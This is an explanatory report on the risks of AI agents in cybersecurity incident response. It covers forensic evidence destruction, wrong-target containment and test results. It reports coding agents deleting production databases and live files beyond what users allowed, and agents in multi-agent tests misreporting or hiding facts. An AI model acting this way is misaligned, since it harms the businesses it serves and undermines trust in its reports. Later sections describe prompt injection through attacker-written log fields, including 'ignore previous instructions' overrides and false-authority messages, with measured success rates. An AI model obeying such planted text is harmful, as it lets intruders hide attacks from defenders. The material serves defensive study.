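# Security of AI-driven incident response: the risks of letting agents run forensic commands and consume threat intelligence

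## What does an AI agent do in incident response, and what access does it need?

Incident response means detecting, investigating, containing and recovering from an intrusion into computer systems. The intruder may be a criminal group that encrypts a company's files and demands a ransom, a foreign intelligence service copying documents, or someone who has bought an employee's password. Until recently, people did nearly all of the investigating, using software that collected records and raised alarms. Organisations are now handing parts of the investigation to responder agents, which are language models that call tools in a loop, choosing each step from the results of the last.

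A responder agent can search logs, run commands on a suspect computer and read what others have published about an attacker. Some agents can also disconnect a machine from the network or disable an account. The attacker may still be in the network while the agent works, and the attacker wrote some of what the agent reads.

### How organisations respond to an intrusion

Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) divide incident response work into six "Functions" in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, the third revision of SP 800-61, the standard reference from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Govern, Identify and Protect are preparation: setting policy, knowing which systems the organisation has and what threatens them, and putting safeguards such as backups in place. Detect, Respond and Recover make up the response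 itself. Under Detect, staff and software look for signs of an attack and declare an incident when the signs meet agreed criteria. Respond covers working out what happened, telling the people who need to know, containment (stopping the intrusion from spreading, for instance by isolating a computer) and eradication (removing whatever the intruder left behind). Recover means restoring systems from clean backups and checking that they work.

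The previous edition, from 2012, instead had four phases, which much writing on the subject still uses: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Nelson and colleagues dropped this cycle because it assumed that incidents were rare and that a separate team could resolve them in a day or two, but recovery now often takes weeks or months.

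Incident response has aims besides stopping the intruder quickly. Nelson and colleagues tell organisations to weigh a fast return to normal against watching the attacker or investigating more thoroughly. They also ask responders to preserve the integrity and provenance of the data they collect, and to treat it as evidence even if nobody expects a prosecution.

Most daily incident response work happens in a security operations centre (SOC), the team and tools that watch an organisation's systems for attacks and handle alerts. Junior analysts typically triage alerts, deciding which are real, and help senior analysts with deeper investigations. As an incident grows, it also involves lawyers, who advise on notification and evidence; system owners, who know what will break if a system stops; and senior managers, who may keep for themselves the decision to shut down a critical service. Nelson and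 colleagues want the organisation's policy to state in advance which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment. The policy also needs to cover any agent that is technically able to do so.

Three kinds of software support these people. Endpoint detection and response tools run on each endpoint, such as a laptop or server, where they record what programs do and can take actions such as isolating the machine. A SIEM (security information and event management) system gathers logs from across the network and raises an alert when they match a rule or depart from normal activity. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), a survey of 444 practitioners for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, found that endpoint alerts trigger a response in 86% of SOCs, SIEM alerts in 78%, and user reports in 77%.

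The remaining kind, SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response), runs playbooks, which are fixed lists of actions triggered by a particular event. Examples in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) include quarantining a system, blocking network traffic and revoking credentials. So containment was already being automated before language models were used for it, and NIST's guide allows automated containment, provided that human responders can also choose actions manually.

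All this software has not solved the problem of alert volume. Dropzone AI, a company that sells AI investigation tools, found in a survey that 55% of alerts are never investigated or validated, according to ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*. The company has a commercial interest in that number, but SOCs have long complained about the volume, and it is the main reason they want agents.

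### One incident, step by step

In a hypothetical case, an employee in a wholesale company's accounts department opens a malicious attachment on a Windows laptop, which lets an intruder run programs there under the employee's account. That account can also open files on a Linux file server that holds the company's orders and invoices, so the intruder can reach the server too.

The company's responder agent has three tools. An endpoint query tool searches telemetry (logs, alerts and other records) already collected from the laptop and the server, and can also query either machine live, for example to list running programs. A shell (a text interface that runs any command it receives) runs on an analysis machine and has administrator credentials for the laptop and the server. A web retrieval tool fetches search results and pages.

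The work starts when an alert shows that a word processor on the laptop has launched a script, and that the script has contacted a domain nobody in the company had contacted before. The alert goes into the model's context, the text from which the model generates its next output. The context already contains the company's instructions and descriptions of the tools. The model writes a brief plan and a request to list every program the laptop started around the time of the alert. Ordinary software executes the request and adds the result to the context. The result shows that the script created a scheduled task that makes Windows start a program at every login.

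The domain is an indicator, a specific sign of an attack, so the agent looks it up using web retrieval. It finds a security firm's report linking the domain to a ransomware group that targets file servers. The agent changes its plan based on the report and uses the shell to read the server's login records. It finds that the employee's account connected from the laptop at three in the morning.

The agent now has to decide what the login means. The employee may have been working late, a backup may have run, or the intruder may be moving to the server. If the agent concludes that it was the intruder, it can cut off the laptop and disable the account. It could also stop file sharing on the server, which would protect the invoices but halt the order desk. The result of whatever it does is added to its context, and the next round begins.

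*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent with a shell, a set of forensic tools and permission to install more. In one example, the agent uses the shell to run a traffic analysis program on a network recording and gets back a long series of connection attempts from one address to many ports of another, the usual trace of someone scanning for a way in. Forensic output can be too long for a model to take in at once, so the agent cuts long output into segments, has a language model summarise them, and plans its next step from the summary instead of the raw record.

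The best of the 11 models that Jajodia and colleagues tested answered every question correctly in 8 of 25 investigations. This score is poor evidence about current models, because even the newest ones tested, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, date from 2025. A more important limitation is that the researchers assumed the forensic artefacts, the traces that show what happened on a system, were intact and accessible. A live intruder has every reason to tamper with these artefacts or block access to them.

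A fixed playbook would handle the same alert differently. Someone at the company would have written a rule months before to quarantine the machine, revoke the user's credentials and open a ticket if a word processor launches a script that contacts an unknown domain. The details of the alert can select a branch or fill in a machine's name, but they cannot add an action that the playbook's author left out. This makes a playbook easy to review but rigid. It would not have followed the trail to the file server unless its author had foreseen that trail. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that a badly configured playbook can also treat normal behaviour as an attack and isolate a system that people are using, but the company can then find the faulty rule and correct it.

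The agent writes its commands during the incident, so nobody has seen them beforehand. It can quickly follow evidence that no playbook anticipated. A promotional SC Media article about Google's security agents describes investigations that used to take half an hour and now take a minute. The drawback of this flexibility is that the text in the agent's context helps determine what it does next, no matter who wrote that text.

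### Prompt injection, and why this setting is unusual

Prompt injection is text placed in material a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. The attacker doesn't need access to the AI system. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains a hidden sentence telling the model to approve it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, and it is the form relevant to responder agents.

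The weakness comes from the way language models process text. A well-written database program keeps commands and stored data apart, so the data can't run as a command. A language model receives the company's instructions, the alert and the contents of a log file as one sequence of tokens (word fragments), and predicts what comes next. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting failure "instruction boundary collapse". Developers can train a model to give priority to its instructions, or mark untrusted passages as data. David C accepts that such measures make attacks harder, but thinks there is a good chance that no complete fix will ever exist. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning an assistant with privileges that an outsider can talk it into misusing.

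Any system that reads outside text has this problem, but an email assistant reads mostly harmless messages, while a responder agent starts work because an intruder may already be present. In the wholesale company's case, the intruder chose the script's name, the command that launched it and the scheduled task's description. If the intruder tries to log in to the file server with a made-up username, the server may well record that username in its log. The intruder doesn't need to tamper with the logging system for these words to reach the agent, because the system normally records them and the agent normally reads the record.

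David C relays a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to the level of whichever party's text it is processing. This is workable for an email assistant, though inconvenient. An incident response agent that followed the rule would lose its administrator rights when it opened the first log, at about the time it starts to need them, unless its designers had separated reading from acting.

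David C measures the risk of a system that calls tools by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. The intruder at the wholesale company began with the rights of one accounts employee. The agent's shell has administrator rights on two machines, so deceiving the agent could give the intruder more access than the original break-in did.

### Four levels of access

An agent with the least access can only read the copies of logs and endpoint records that the SOC already stores, and cannot alter the machines they came from. Brett Candon of Dropzone AI told ITPro that the company's agent works in a "read-only, investigate-only mode" with no privileges to act. A read-only agent can still leak sensitive records if it has a way to send them out. It can also reach the wrong verdict, and an analyst who trusts that verdict may close a real incident or isolate a healthy server.

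Stored records are rarely complete, so investigators also want to query live systems. A running program's memory, or a file that no one has copied, exists only on the machine. But an intruder who controls the machine can falsify the results. The query also leaves traces, because running any program uses memory and may write to logs, and an attentive intruder may notice it.

An agent also uses the web to look up threat intelligence, which is information that security firms, public agencies and volunteers publish about attackers, their methods and their infrastructure. Threat intelligence is usually what connects an unfamiliar domain with an attacker, and 68% of respondents in Crowley's survey used it for incident response. But anyone can publish a web page, including the intruder. Requests also send information out, so if the agent visits a site that the intruder runs, the intruder can see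 the visit and may conclude that the investigation has begun.

The last level is permission to change systems, such as by isolating an endpoint, killing a process, disabling an account, deleting a file or rewriting a detection rule. An agent cannot contain an incident without this access, but its mistakes take effect directly unless the organisation has an analyst review its actions first.

These levels are harder to separate in real products, which may grant several through one connection. LimaCharlie, a security company, lets agents connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to external tools and returning the results. According to LimaCharlie's *MCP Server* documentation, a connected agent can search historical telemetry, investigate endpoints in real time, look up threat intelligence, isolate machines and kill processes. It can also manage the platform's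 detection rules and stored secrets. An organisation that connects an agent to search old logs should therefore check what else the connection allows.

A shell makes the levels of access even harder to separate. The wholesale company's agent uses one to read login records, but the same administrator credentials would let it delete them. The agent can therefore change both machines, even if the company thinks of the shell as a way to query live systems and describes it that way in the agent's instructions.

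Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, similarly distinguish an agent that summarises alerts from one that changes access rules or patches live software. After reviewing 100 papers on security agents, they conclude that researchers have built agents that can act, but not yet agents with bounded authority or auditable behaviour.

### How many organisations use agents in 2026

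Surveys from the second half of 2026 differ by a factor of three on how many security teams use AI agents. Flashpoint, a threat intelligence vendor, found that 25% of security teams actively use agentic AI, 20% are piloting it, 35% are examining it and 20% have no plans to use it (Palmer, *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool*, October 2026). Strike48, a security startup, found that 74% of SOCs have deployed agents, up from 36% in May (Infosecurity Magazine, *Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use Grows*).

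Part of the gap probably comes from who answered. Strike48 polled 534 security and IT leaders, all at organisations with at least 200 employees and an existing security operations function. Leaders can also have a more favourable view than their staff. Crowley found that 59% of security leaders, but only 32% of practitioners, thought management paid close attention to SOC hiring and retention. "Deployed" may also cover anything from one narrow trial upwards, and 49% of Strike48's respondents used agents for more than one purpose. The share of organisations that have deployed agents seems likely to be between a quarter and three quarters.

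Adoption figures are higher when AI use is defined more loosely. Crowley found that 79% of respondents used AI or machine learning tools of some kind, but only 36% had made them part of a defined workflow. Much of that use involves no agent. SOC practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) described using language models to summarise the day's threat intelligence and to explain logs from unfamiliar devices. They wanted the models to remain supportive tools, with people responsible for the outcome.

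People still do much of the work. ExtraHop, a network security vendor, reported in September that 68% of threat detections need manual intervention to resolve, and that investigation is the most manual stage (ITPro, *Two-thirds of cyber threats still require manual resolution*). Wider use of AI has not brought satisfaction with the results. In a separate SANS survey on AI, 63% of respondents reported significant shortcomings in threat detection and response, up from 45% the year before (Infosecurity Magazine, *SANS Warns of AI Governance Gap as Use by Security Teams Surges*).

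Strike48 also asked how much autonomy teams give their agents. At 47% of teams, people execute the actions or approve them in advance, while 23% let agents act within defined boundaries and 30% allow high or full autonomy. If those answers are accurate, about half of the teams that have agents let them take at least some actions without a person approving each one.

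## How can an agent damage systems or evidence when nobody is deceiving it?

Even if every log is accurate and no web page contains a hidden instruction, an agent with a shell can erase the traces it is looking for, disconnect a healthy server or delete data the business needs. People make these mistakes too, but an agent can make them faster, using commands that nobody has reviewed. Guidance written for human responders over the past two decades explains most of these errors.

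### How ordinary commands destroy evidence

Some evidence on a computer lasts for years and some for less than a second. Brezinski and Killalea (2002), in *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving*, a document usually known as RFC 3227, tell responders to collect the shortest-lived evidence first. They give this order of volatility for a typical system:

1. the processor's registers and cache
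2. memory, the list of running processes, and tables of network routes and neighbours
3. temporary file systems
4. the disk
5. logs and monitoring data held on other machines
6. the physical configuration and network layout
7. archival media

A reboot erases the first two levels and often the third. On the wholesale company's laptop, that would remove the list of running programs, the details of any open connection to the attacker's domain, and whatever the intruder kept only in memory, possibly including a password or an encryption key. Brezinski and Killalea advise against shutting a machine down before collection is complete, partly because the intruder may have altered the shutdown scripts to destroy evidence.

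Killing one process does less damage, but it still discards that process's memory. On Linux it can also lose the program's file, because intruders sometimes delete the file after starting the program, and an investigator can recover its contents only while the program is running. Restoring a machine from a clean backup overwrites the disk, including the scheduled task, the remains of deleted files and any logs not sent elsewhere. The company would get a working laptop back, but might never learn whether the intruder copied its invoices.

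Even reading can change evidence. Many file systems record when someone last opened each file, and those times could help show which invoices the intruder looked at. If the file server records every access, an agent that searches the whole invoice folder replaces the intruder's access times with its own. Linux now skips many of these updates by default, so the loss is often smaller than it was in 2002. Running a command on a live system may also overwrite traces left in memory by a program that has already exited.

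For these reasons, Brezinski and Killalea recommend that responders collect evidence first and analyse it later, copying the disk bit by bit and then working on a second copy. An agent that uses each result to choose its next step instead analyses evidence while collecting it. Restarting, killing processes and reinstalling software are also standard remedies for ordinary computer faults, so a model trained on troubleshooting advice will probably suggest them readily.

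The chain of custody records who found each piece of evidence, who handled it, where they kept it and when it changed hands. Without this record, a court may not accept that the evidence is authentic. Before any court case, investigators also need the record to tell the agent's activity from an intruder's. The company's agent logs in to the file server as an administrator, and an intruder with stolen administrator credentials would leave similar traces. Investigators can only tell them apart with an exact list of what the agent ran and when. The agent's own summary is not enough, since it may leave out a command or describe it wrongly.

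Brezinski and Killalea also ask for methods that independent experts can reproduce and procedures that leave few decisions to make during collection. An agent may choose different commands when given the same incident twice. However, Brezinski and Killalea also recommend automating collection where possible, for speed and accuracy. A fixed script that saves memory and logs before the agent starts would satisfy both requests.

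### Seven common mistakes

In September 2020 the cybersecurity authorities of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint advice on investigating intrusions. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency released it as advisory AA20-245A (CISA, 2020). *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, 2020) has the full text, which lists seven common mistakes, all of which the wholesale company's agent could make.

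| Mistake | How the agent could make it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning up before anyone has saved the data | It kills the script and deletes the scheduled task as soon as it finds them | The company loses the memory and files that show what the intruder did |
| Touching the attacker's infrastructure | It opens the unfamiliar domain to see what is there | The intruder notices the visit and hides or speeds up |
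| Blocking that infrastructure too early | It adds the domain to the firewall's block list | The intruder switches to a domain that nobody is watching |
| Resetting passwords too early | It resets only the accounts employee's password | The intruder continues with another stolen account |
| Failing to keep logs | It reads the server's login records but does not save them before the server overwrites them | Nobody can establish when the intruder first got in |
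| Communicating over the affected network | It posts its findings in the company's ordinary chat system | The intruder may read the response plan |
| Fixing only the symptom | It blocks the domain and closes the ticket | The malicious program and the way in both remain |

Most of these mistakes are single tool calls that look helpful at the time. The second is particularly easy to make with a web retrieval tool, because fetching a report about the domain and fetching the domain itself differ only in the address.

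The agencies' advice to avoid tipping off the attacker conflicts with speed, one of the main attractions of an agent. If ransomware is already encrypting the file server, the company should not wait for a complete copy of memory. CISA now keeps its notice of the advisory in an archive of material that may not reflect current policy. The facts about volatile evidence have not changed, but the advice on waiting is the part most open to dispute.

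Some actions avoid part of this conflict. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security suggests reducing the privileges of affected accounts when an organisation needs to contain an attacker without alerting them. Aaron Bugal of the security company Sophos told PCQuest that its systems can stop a suspicious process from moving between machines, or block a user from opening new sessions, before analysts finish investigating. Disconnecting a laptop from the network also preserves its memory, as long as the laptop stays on. But Brezinski and Killalea warn that disconnecting a machine can trigger "deadman switches", programs that wipe evidence when they lose their connection.

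### Wrong targets and invented commands

An agent can identify the intrusion correctly and still act on the wrong machine. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four models on simulated incidents in which an attacker sends a phishing email, uses stolen credentials, moves to other machines and tries to take data. The models could search logs, isolate computers, block domains and reset users. Each model handled 40 incidents, with up to 15 steps per incident.

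Whenever the models acted, they identified the real threat, but they often also acted against healthy systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took at least one wrong containment action in 45% of incidents, and GPT-5.2 did so in 82.5%. GPT-5.2 typically began containment at the fourth step, while Sonnet 4.5 began at the tenth or eleventh. Across the four models, only 38% to 54% of containment actions came after the model had fetched trusted evidence about the target.

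Deception may have caused some of these errors, because Barnes planted prompt injections in every scenario. But the models acted on each type of injection in at most 25% of incidents, so most of the wrong actions probably had another cause. The instructions may have contributed, since they listed every containment tool with an example of its use. The models are also about a year old. Even so, the results suggest that organisations should test both whether an agent finds the attacker and whether it leaves healthy systems alone.

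An agent can also invent part of a command. *DFIR-Metric* (Cherif, Bisztray and colleagues, 2025) had models write scripts to search disk images. The scripts sometimes crashed because they referred to files, paths, commands or software libraries that did not exist. A crash wastes time but usually does little harm. A wrong argument that happens to be valid is more dangerous. For example, operating systems reuse process numbers, so an agent that kills "process 4120" from an old listing may stop a different program from the one it investigated. Restricting an agent to a fixed list of actions would rule out invented commands, but the agent could still choose the wrong target.

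The damage from acting on the wrong target depends on what else relies on that target. Suppose the login at three in the morning came from a backup job that ran under the employee's account. Disabling the account would stop the backups, and perhaps nobody would notice until the company needed a backup. Stopping file sharing on the server would halt the order desk immediately.

In a factory or a water plant, a wrong containment action could injure someone. Operators may monitor pressures and temperatures on an ordinary Windows computer. If an agent isolates that computer, the machinery may keep running while the operators can't see what it is doing. Isolating a server that passes readings between controllers could stop the process abruptly or leave it running on old values. Bugal told PCQuest that people may still need to make the final decision where essential systems or human safety are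 at stake.

Agents working together may not catch each other's mistakes. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents working for different people or organisations had to cooperate or negotiate. It found no case in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. Some agents reported that a file was "not provided" when another agent had it and nobody had asked for it. In some simulated security incidents, an agent named the right computer in its written account but the wrong one in the field for the containment target.

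One agent in those security incidents had private instructions to hide the truth, so the incidents are not pure examples of honest error. But agents also failed to check each other's claims in tasks where they all shared a goal. A company that divides an investigation between a log agent and a containment agent should therefore not assume that the containment agent will verify the log agent's findings.

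### Agents that deleted live data

Several people have described losing data to an AI agent in 2026. The following cases come from software development or office work, not incident response.

In April, Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, wrote on X that a coding agent had deleted the company's production database and its backups. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* quotes the post. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. According to TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'*, it ran into a credential mismatch and made the deletion on its own initiative. The cloud provider, Railway, accepted the request without asking for confirmation. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports more than 30 hours of disruption, though PocketOS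 eventually recovered the data.

In September a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds. The developer had told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone, according to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*. The test copy contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to another location. The agent wrote a script to clear out the copy, and the script followed the junctions into the live files. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* adds that the script had some protection against deleting linked folders, but none for folders nested below them. The deletion also destroyed the stored version history. The case rests on one person's account, and the developer has since removed the post.

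William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update page numbers in old lecture notes and came back from lunch to find that it had deleted a syllabus and a year of notes. He recovered them from Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. The evidence is weaker for another widely reported case, in which Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, relays a report that an agent deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality competition's next season.

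These accounts do not show how often agents delete things, because people rarely post about tasks that went well. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases of agents causing damage with no attacker involved, but it too includes only failures, and Cyera sells products that address the problem. The cases are better evidence of how the damage happens. At PocketOS, one request could destroy both the data and the backups. The Reddit developer's agent had a sensible instruction and a script that seemed to follow it.

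A responder agent with an administrator shell could fail in the same ways, and some of the damage would be harder to repair. Baude had another copy of the notes, but there is no second copy of a compromised laptop's memory unless someone saved one before the agent acted.

### How often agents get investigations wrong

Models are better at answering questions about forensics than at doing forensic work. Cherif and colleagues gave models 700 multiple-choice questions based on professional certifications and official documents, and GPT-4.1 averaged 93%. They also set practical challenges, such as analysing logs and decoding hidden data, with three versions of each. GPT-4.1 solved all three versions of only 28% of the challenges. It answered all 150 questions and got 103 wrong, while GPT-4o skipped 18. No model got more than five right out of about 500 tasks that required a script to search a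 disk image.

Those scores are from early 2025 models and exclude reasoning models. The models could not run code during the practical challenges, and a small formatting error could make a search result count as wrong. Current agents, which can test a script and fix it, would very likely do much better. Answering a question the model should have skipped is still a relevant failure, because a responder agent also needs to recognise when it lacks the evidence to act.

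*SecLog-Bench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested that ability on eight newer models in May and June 2026. The models read logs from simulated attacks and had to say whether each attack had reached preparation, execution or result, or that the evidence was insufficient. For example, a web server's log may show a request to print the system's list of users, but this only shows that the request arrived. The computer's audit log may show that the command ran, and the network traffic may show that the attacker received the list.

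The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was right in 44% of 216 cases, while guessing would have been right in 25%. Some correct answers also came from faulty reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the best at recognising when the evidence was insufficient, but it did so only half the time. In the other half, it named a stage that the evidence did not support.

The test was artificial because the models received a fixed, compressed set of evidence and could not search for more, as a responder agent normally would. Wang and colleagues also drew their own boundaries between the stages, and stronger models have appeared since June. The scores probably understate what a current agent can do with full access to the logs. But an intruder may have deleted some of those logs, and the agent would then face much the same choice between guessing and admitting that it doesn't know.

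Agents do better at deciding whether an alert is real. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tested an Amazon Web Services agent on 794 cases derived from 129 patterns in past incidents. The agent recognised 97.1% of the real attacks, missing 14 of 475. It correctly dismissed 73.4% of the harmless alerts, but mistook the other 85 of 319 for attacks. The researchers estimate that human analysts under time pressure catch 85–90% of real attacks and dismiss 70–80% of harmless alerts. That estimate comes from general operational data, not from the cases the agent faced.

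The agent found only 42% of the further facts that experts expected a thorough investigation of a real attack to uncover. It was also much worse at dismissing harmless alerts about malicious files, getting only 48% right. This is the kind of alert that started the wholesale company's incident. Begimher and colleagues attribute these poor results to the agent having only cloud audit records, which do not show what programs do inside a machine. The 48% figure is uncertain because the results for the four categories of alert imply about 100 false alarms in total instead of 85.

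Begimher and colleagues combined the two rates into one score, giving detecting attacks nine times the weight of dismissing false alarms. They reasoned that a false alarm wastes an analyst's time but causes no direct security harm. That weighting is reasonable for an agent that only reports its verdict, but if the agent acts on the verdict by isolating machines, a false alarm can stop someone's work.

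### Why most isolations can be wrong

An agent can be right about 99% of alerts and still be wrong in most of the cases where it acts, because real attacks are rare among alerts. Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts, of which 50 are real. Its agent isolates the machine in 99% of the real cases and in 1% of the harmless ones:

- real cases: 99% of 50 is about 50 correct isolations
- harmless cases: 1% of 9,950 is about 100 wrong isolations

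The exact total is 149 isolations, two thirds of which are wrong. More generally, if *p* is the share of alerts that are real, *d* the share of real alerts the agent acts on and *f* the share of harmless alerts it acts on, the share of its actions that are wrong is (1 − *p*)*f* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *p* is small, *f* matters far more than *d*. For nine out of ten isolations to be correct in this example, the agent could act on only about one in every 1,800 harmless alerts.

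With the rates that Begimher and colleagues measured, the agent would do much worse. It would isolate about 49 machines correctly and 2,650 wrongly, so 98% of its isolations would be mistakes. These figures are too pessimistic for a real SOC, because the researchers designed their harmless cases to look suspicious, and many ordinary alerts are easier to dismiss. But they show that an error rate similar to a human analyst's would be far too high for an agent that isolates a machine after every positive verdict.

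A high share of wrong isolations may still be acceptable for some machines. In the first example there are about two wrong isolations for each correct one, so automatic isolation is worthwhile if containing a real attack prevents more than twice the harm that a wrong isolation causes. This is almost certainly true for an employee's laptop, where the employee might lose an hour's work to a wrong isolation but a correct one might stop ransomware. Wrongly isolating the file server stops the order desk, so the company would need a much lower error rate there.

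Better evidence before acting also reduces the share of isolations that are wrong. If earlier checks remove most of the harmless alerts, so that one in ten of the remainder is real, the same 99% and 1% rates make only about 8% of isolations wrong. This assumes that the agent's errors are independent of the earlier checks, which they may not be, because the harmless alerts that survive those checks are likely to be the most confusing ones. Errors can also occur together, for instance if a software update makes hundreds of laptops behave in the same unusual way and the agent misreads them all in one morning.

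## Can evidence written by the attacker change what the agent concludes?

Text that an attacker plants in logs or files can change a model's conclusions. How often this happens in tests ranges from never to nearly every time, depending on the wording, the task and the model.

Even a read-only agent is vulnerable to three kinds of manipulation by the intruder at the wholesale company. The intruder might want to hide the intrusion, for example by getting the agent to explain the 3 a.m. login as a backup. The intruder could also blame something harmless, such as a payroll computer, so that analysts isolate the wrong machine while the attack continues elsewhere. Or the intruder could try to discredit the evidence, so that the company stops relying on the records that would expose the intrusion.

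### Which evidence an outsider can write

A failed login with a made-up username is only one way to write into a log without a password. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, and LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* identify fields that outsiders can fill with text of their choice, including the following:

| Record | What the outsider chooses | What the outsider has to do |
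|---|---|---|
| Web server log | The address requested, any data submitted, and the user agent (the text with which a browser identifies itself) | Send a web request |
| Linux remote login log | The username | Fail to log in |
| Windows failed-login event | The account name and domain | Fail to log in over the network |
| Email record | Headers such as the subject line | Send an email |
| DNS log | The domain name in the query | Cause a lookup that the company records |

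A consultant at LevelBlue, a security services company, tested the web, Linux and Windows fields by planting a request in each to change the source address, then having a chatbot summarise the log. All three summaries gave the false address without mentioning the change. The Windows summary also named a payroll workstation as the origin of the failed login, which would send an analyst to the wrong computer. These were single demonstrations on unnamed models, so they show that the attack is possible but not how often it works.

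Length limits gave little protection in the Windows test. The consultant had read that usernames were limited to 20 characters, but Windows recorded 120 characters in the username and another 120 in the domain. Microsoft decided this did not need an immediate fix, according to LevelBlue's *Scenario 3*.

At least one commercial product had the same weakness. *Read Between The Logs* (Matan, 2025) describes an attack that planted instructions in the user agent field of a web request to a system on Google's cloud, which logged them. When a user asked Google's assistant, Gemini Cloud Assist, to explain the log entry, the planted text became part of the model's prompt. Google has since fixed the flaw.

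An intruder who already controls an ordinary account can write much more, including file names, documents, scheduled tasks and comments in scripts. *The Dark Side of Autonomy* (Nakajima, 2026) describes how the security company Sygnia added comments to a PowerShell command that downloads Mimikatz, a well-known tool for stealing Windows passwords. The comments told the model to leave the obvious signs of attack out of its summary. Comments don't affect what a command does, but Windows can log them with it. Sygnia manipulated the AI summaries that SOC analysts see. Nakajima planted text in a scheduled task and made a forensic agent report that it had found no threat.

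Planted text has to survive processing before it can influence a model. A SIEM may cut off long fields or convert unusual characters, which could break an instruction. In *Poisoning the SOC*, Seymour therefore catalogues which attacker-controlled fields pass through a production SIEM and tests whether text in each reaches the agents behind it. Attackers can adapt to some of this processing. In *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) split their instructions across several log entries to get past filters that inspect one entry at a time, and 76.4% of these attacks succeeded.

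### How often planted text works

The most detailed measurements come from Pandey and Bhujang, who created 200 artificial log entries for each test. Of these, 120 recorded attacks, such as attempts to smuggle commands into a database or to log in with stolen passwords, and 80 recorded ordinary activity. The researchers added a short text to one attacker-controlled field in each malicious entry. They compared four kinds of text:

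- **Direct override:** an order to ignore previous instructions and call the entry benign.
- **False authority:** a message that appears to come from a SOC administrator, stating that the entry is on an approved list and asking the model to mark it benign.
- **Structural mimicry:** a fake marker for the end of the log, followed by a fake verdict.
- **Obfuscation:** an override that looks like encoded data.

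OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini then classified each entry as benign, suspicious or malicious, summarised it, or recommended a response. An attack on classification succeeded if the model called a malicious entry benign. An attack on recommendations succeeded if the model advised doing nothing or discouraged escalation. An attack on summaries succeeded if the summary omitted the logged attack, followed the planted instruction or reached a benign verdict that the log contradicted.

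The researchers tested every combination with no defence and with each of three defences. Structured prompting put each field inside labelled tags, with a note telling the model that the contents were untrusted data. Sanitisation added a filter that replaced suspicious phrases. Constrained output used the tags without the filter and limited the answer to a fixed set of labels or sentences. Each success rate below comes from 120 malicious entries.

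| Task | Attack | No defence | Structured prompting | Sanitisation | Constrained output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | False authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Classification | Structural mimicry | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary | False authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary | Structural mimicry | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommendation | False authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
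| Recommendation | Structural mimicry | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

Direct overrides never worked in classification, and their success rate was at most 15% in summaries and 9% in recommendations. Obfuscation never worked in any task. It therefore serves as a control, showing that gpt-4o-mini recognised the malicious entries when the added text had no effect, so the failures in the table are very unlikely to be ordinary mistakes.

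Summaries were the easiest target, probably because a summary can mislead without containing a false statement. A fake verdict can lead the model to omit the attack or describe it mildly. Pandey and Bhujang found that structural mimicry almost always worked on undefended summaries, but by their count it never produced an explicit benign label in them. A monitor that searches for such labels would miss nearly all of these attacks. Their count may be too strict, since the one successful output they print describes the traffic as classified benign.

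Constrained output was the strongest defence by this measure, reducing the average success rate across all attacks and tasks from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8%. But half of the results in that average come from direct overrides and obfuscation, which an attacker would soon abandon. For the two attacks in the table, constrained output reduced the average from 50.5% to 23.5%. An attacker who knew which text worked best for each task could still succeed against it in 20% to 38% of cases.

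Constrained output also did worse than structured prompting alone when false authority targeted classification. The attack succeeded 33% of the time, against 15%, a gap too large to be sampling noise. Pandey and Bhujang point out that the restriction applies after the model has generated its answer, so it cannot stop the false message from influencing that answer. This explains why the restriction failed to help, but not why it made things worse. They suggest that having to choose between two labels pushes a model that defers to the false authority towards "benign". However, their method allowed three labels, and they did not test this explanation. If the restriction did apply only afterwards, converting the model's answer into a fixed label may instead have turned some uncertain answers into benign ones.

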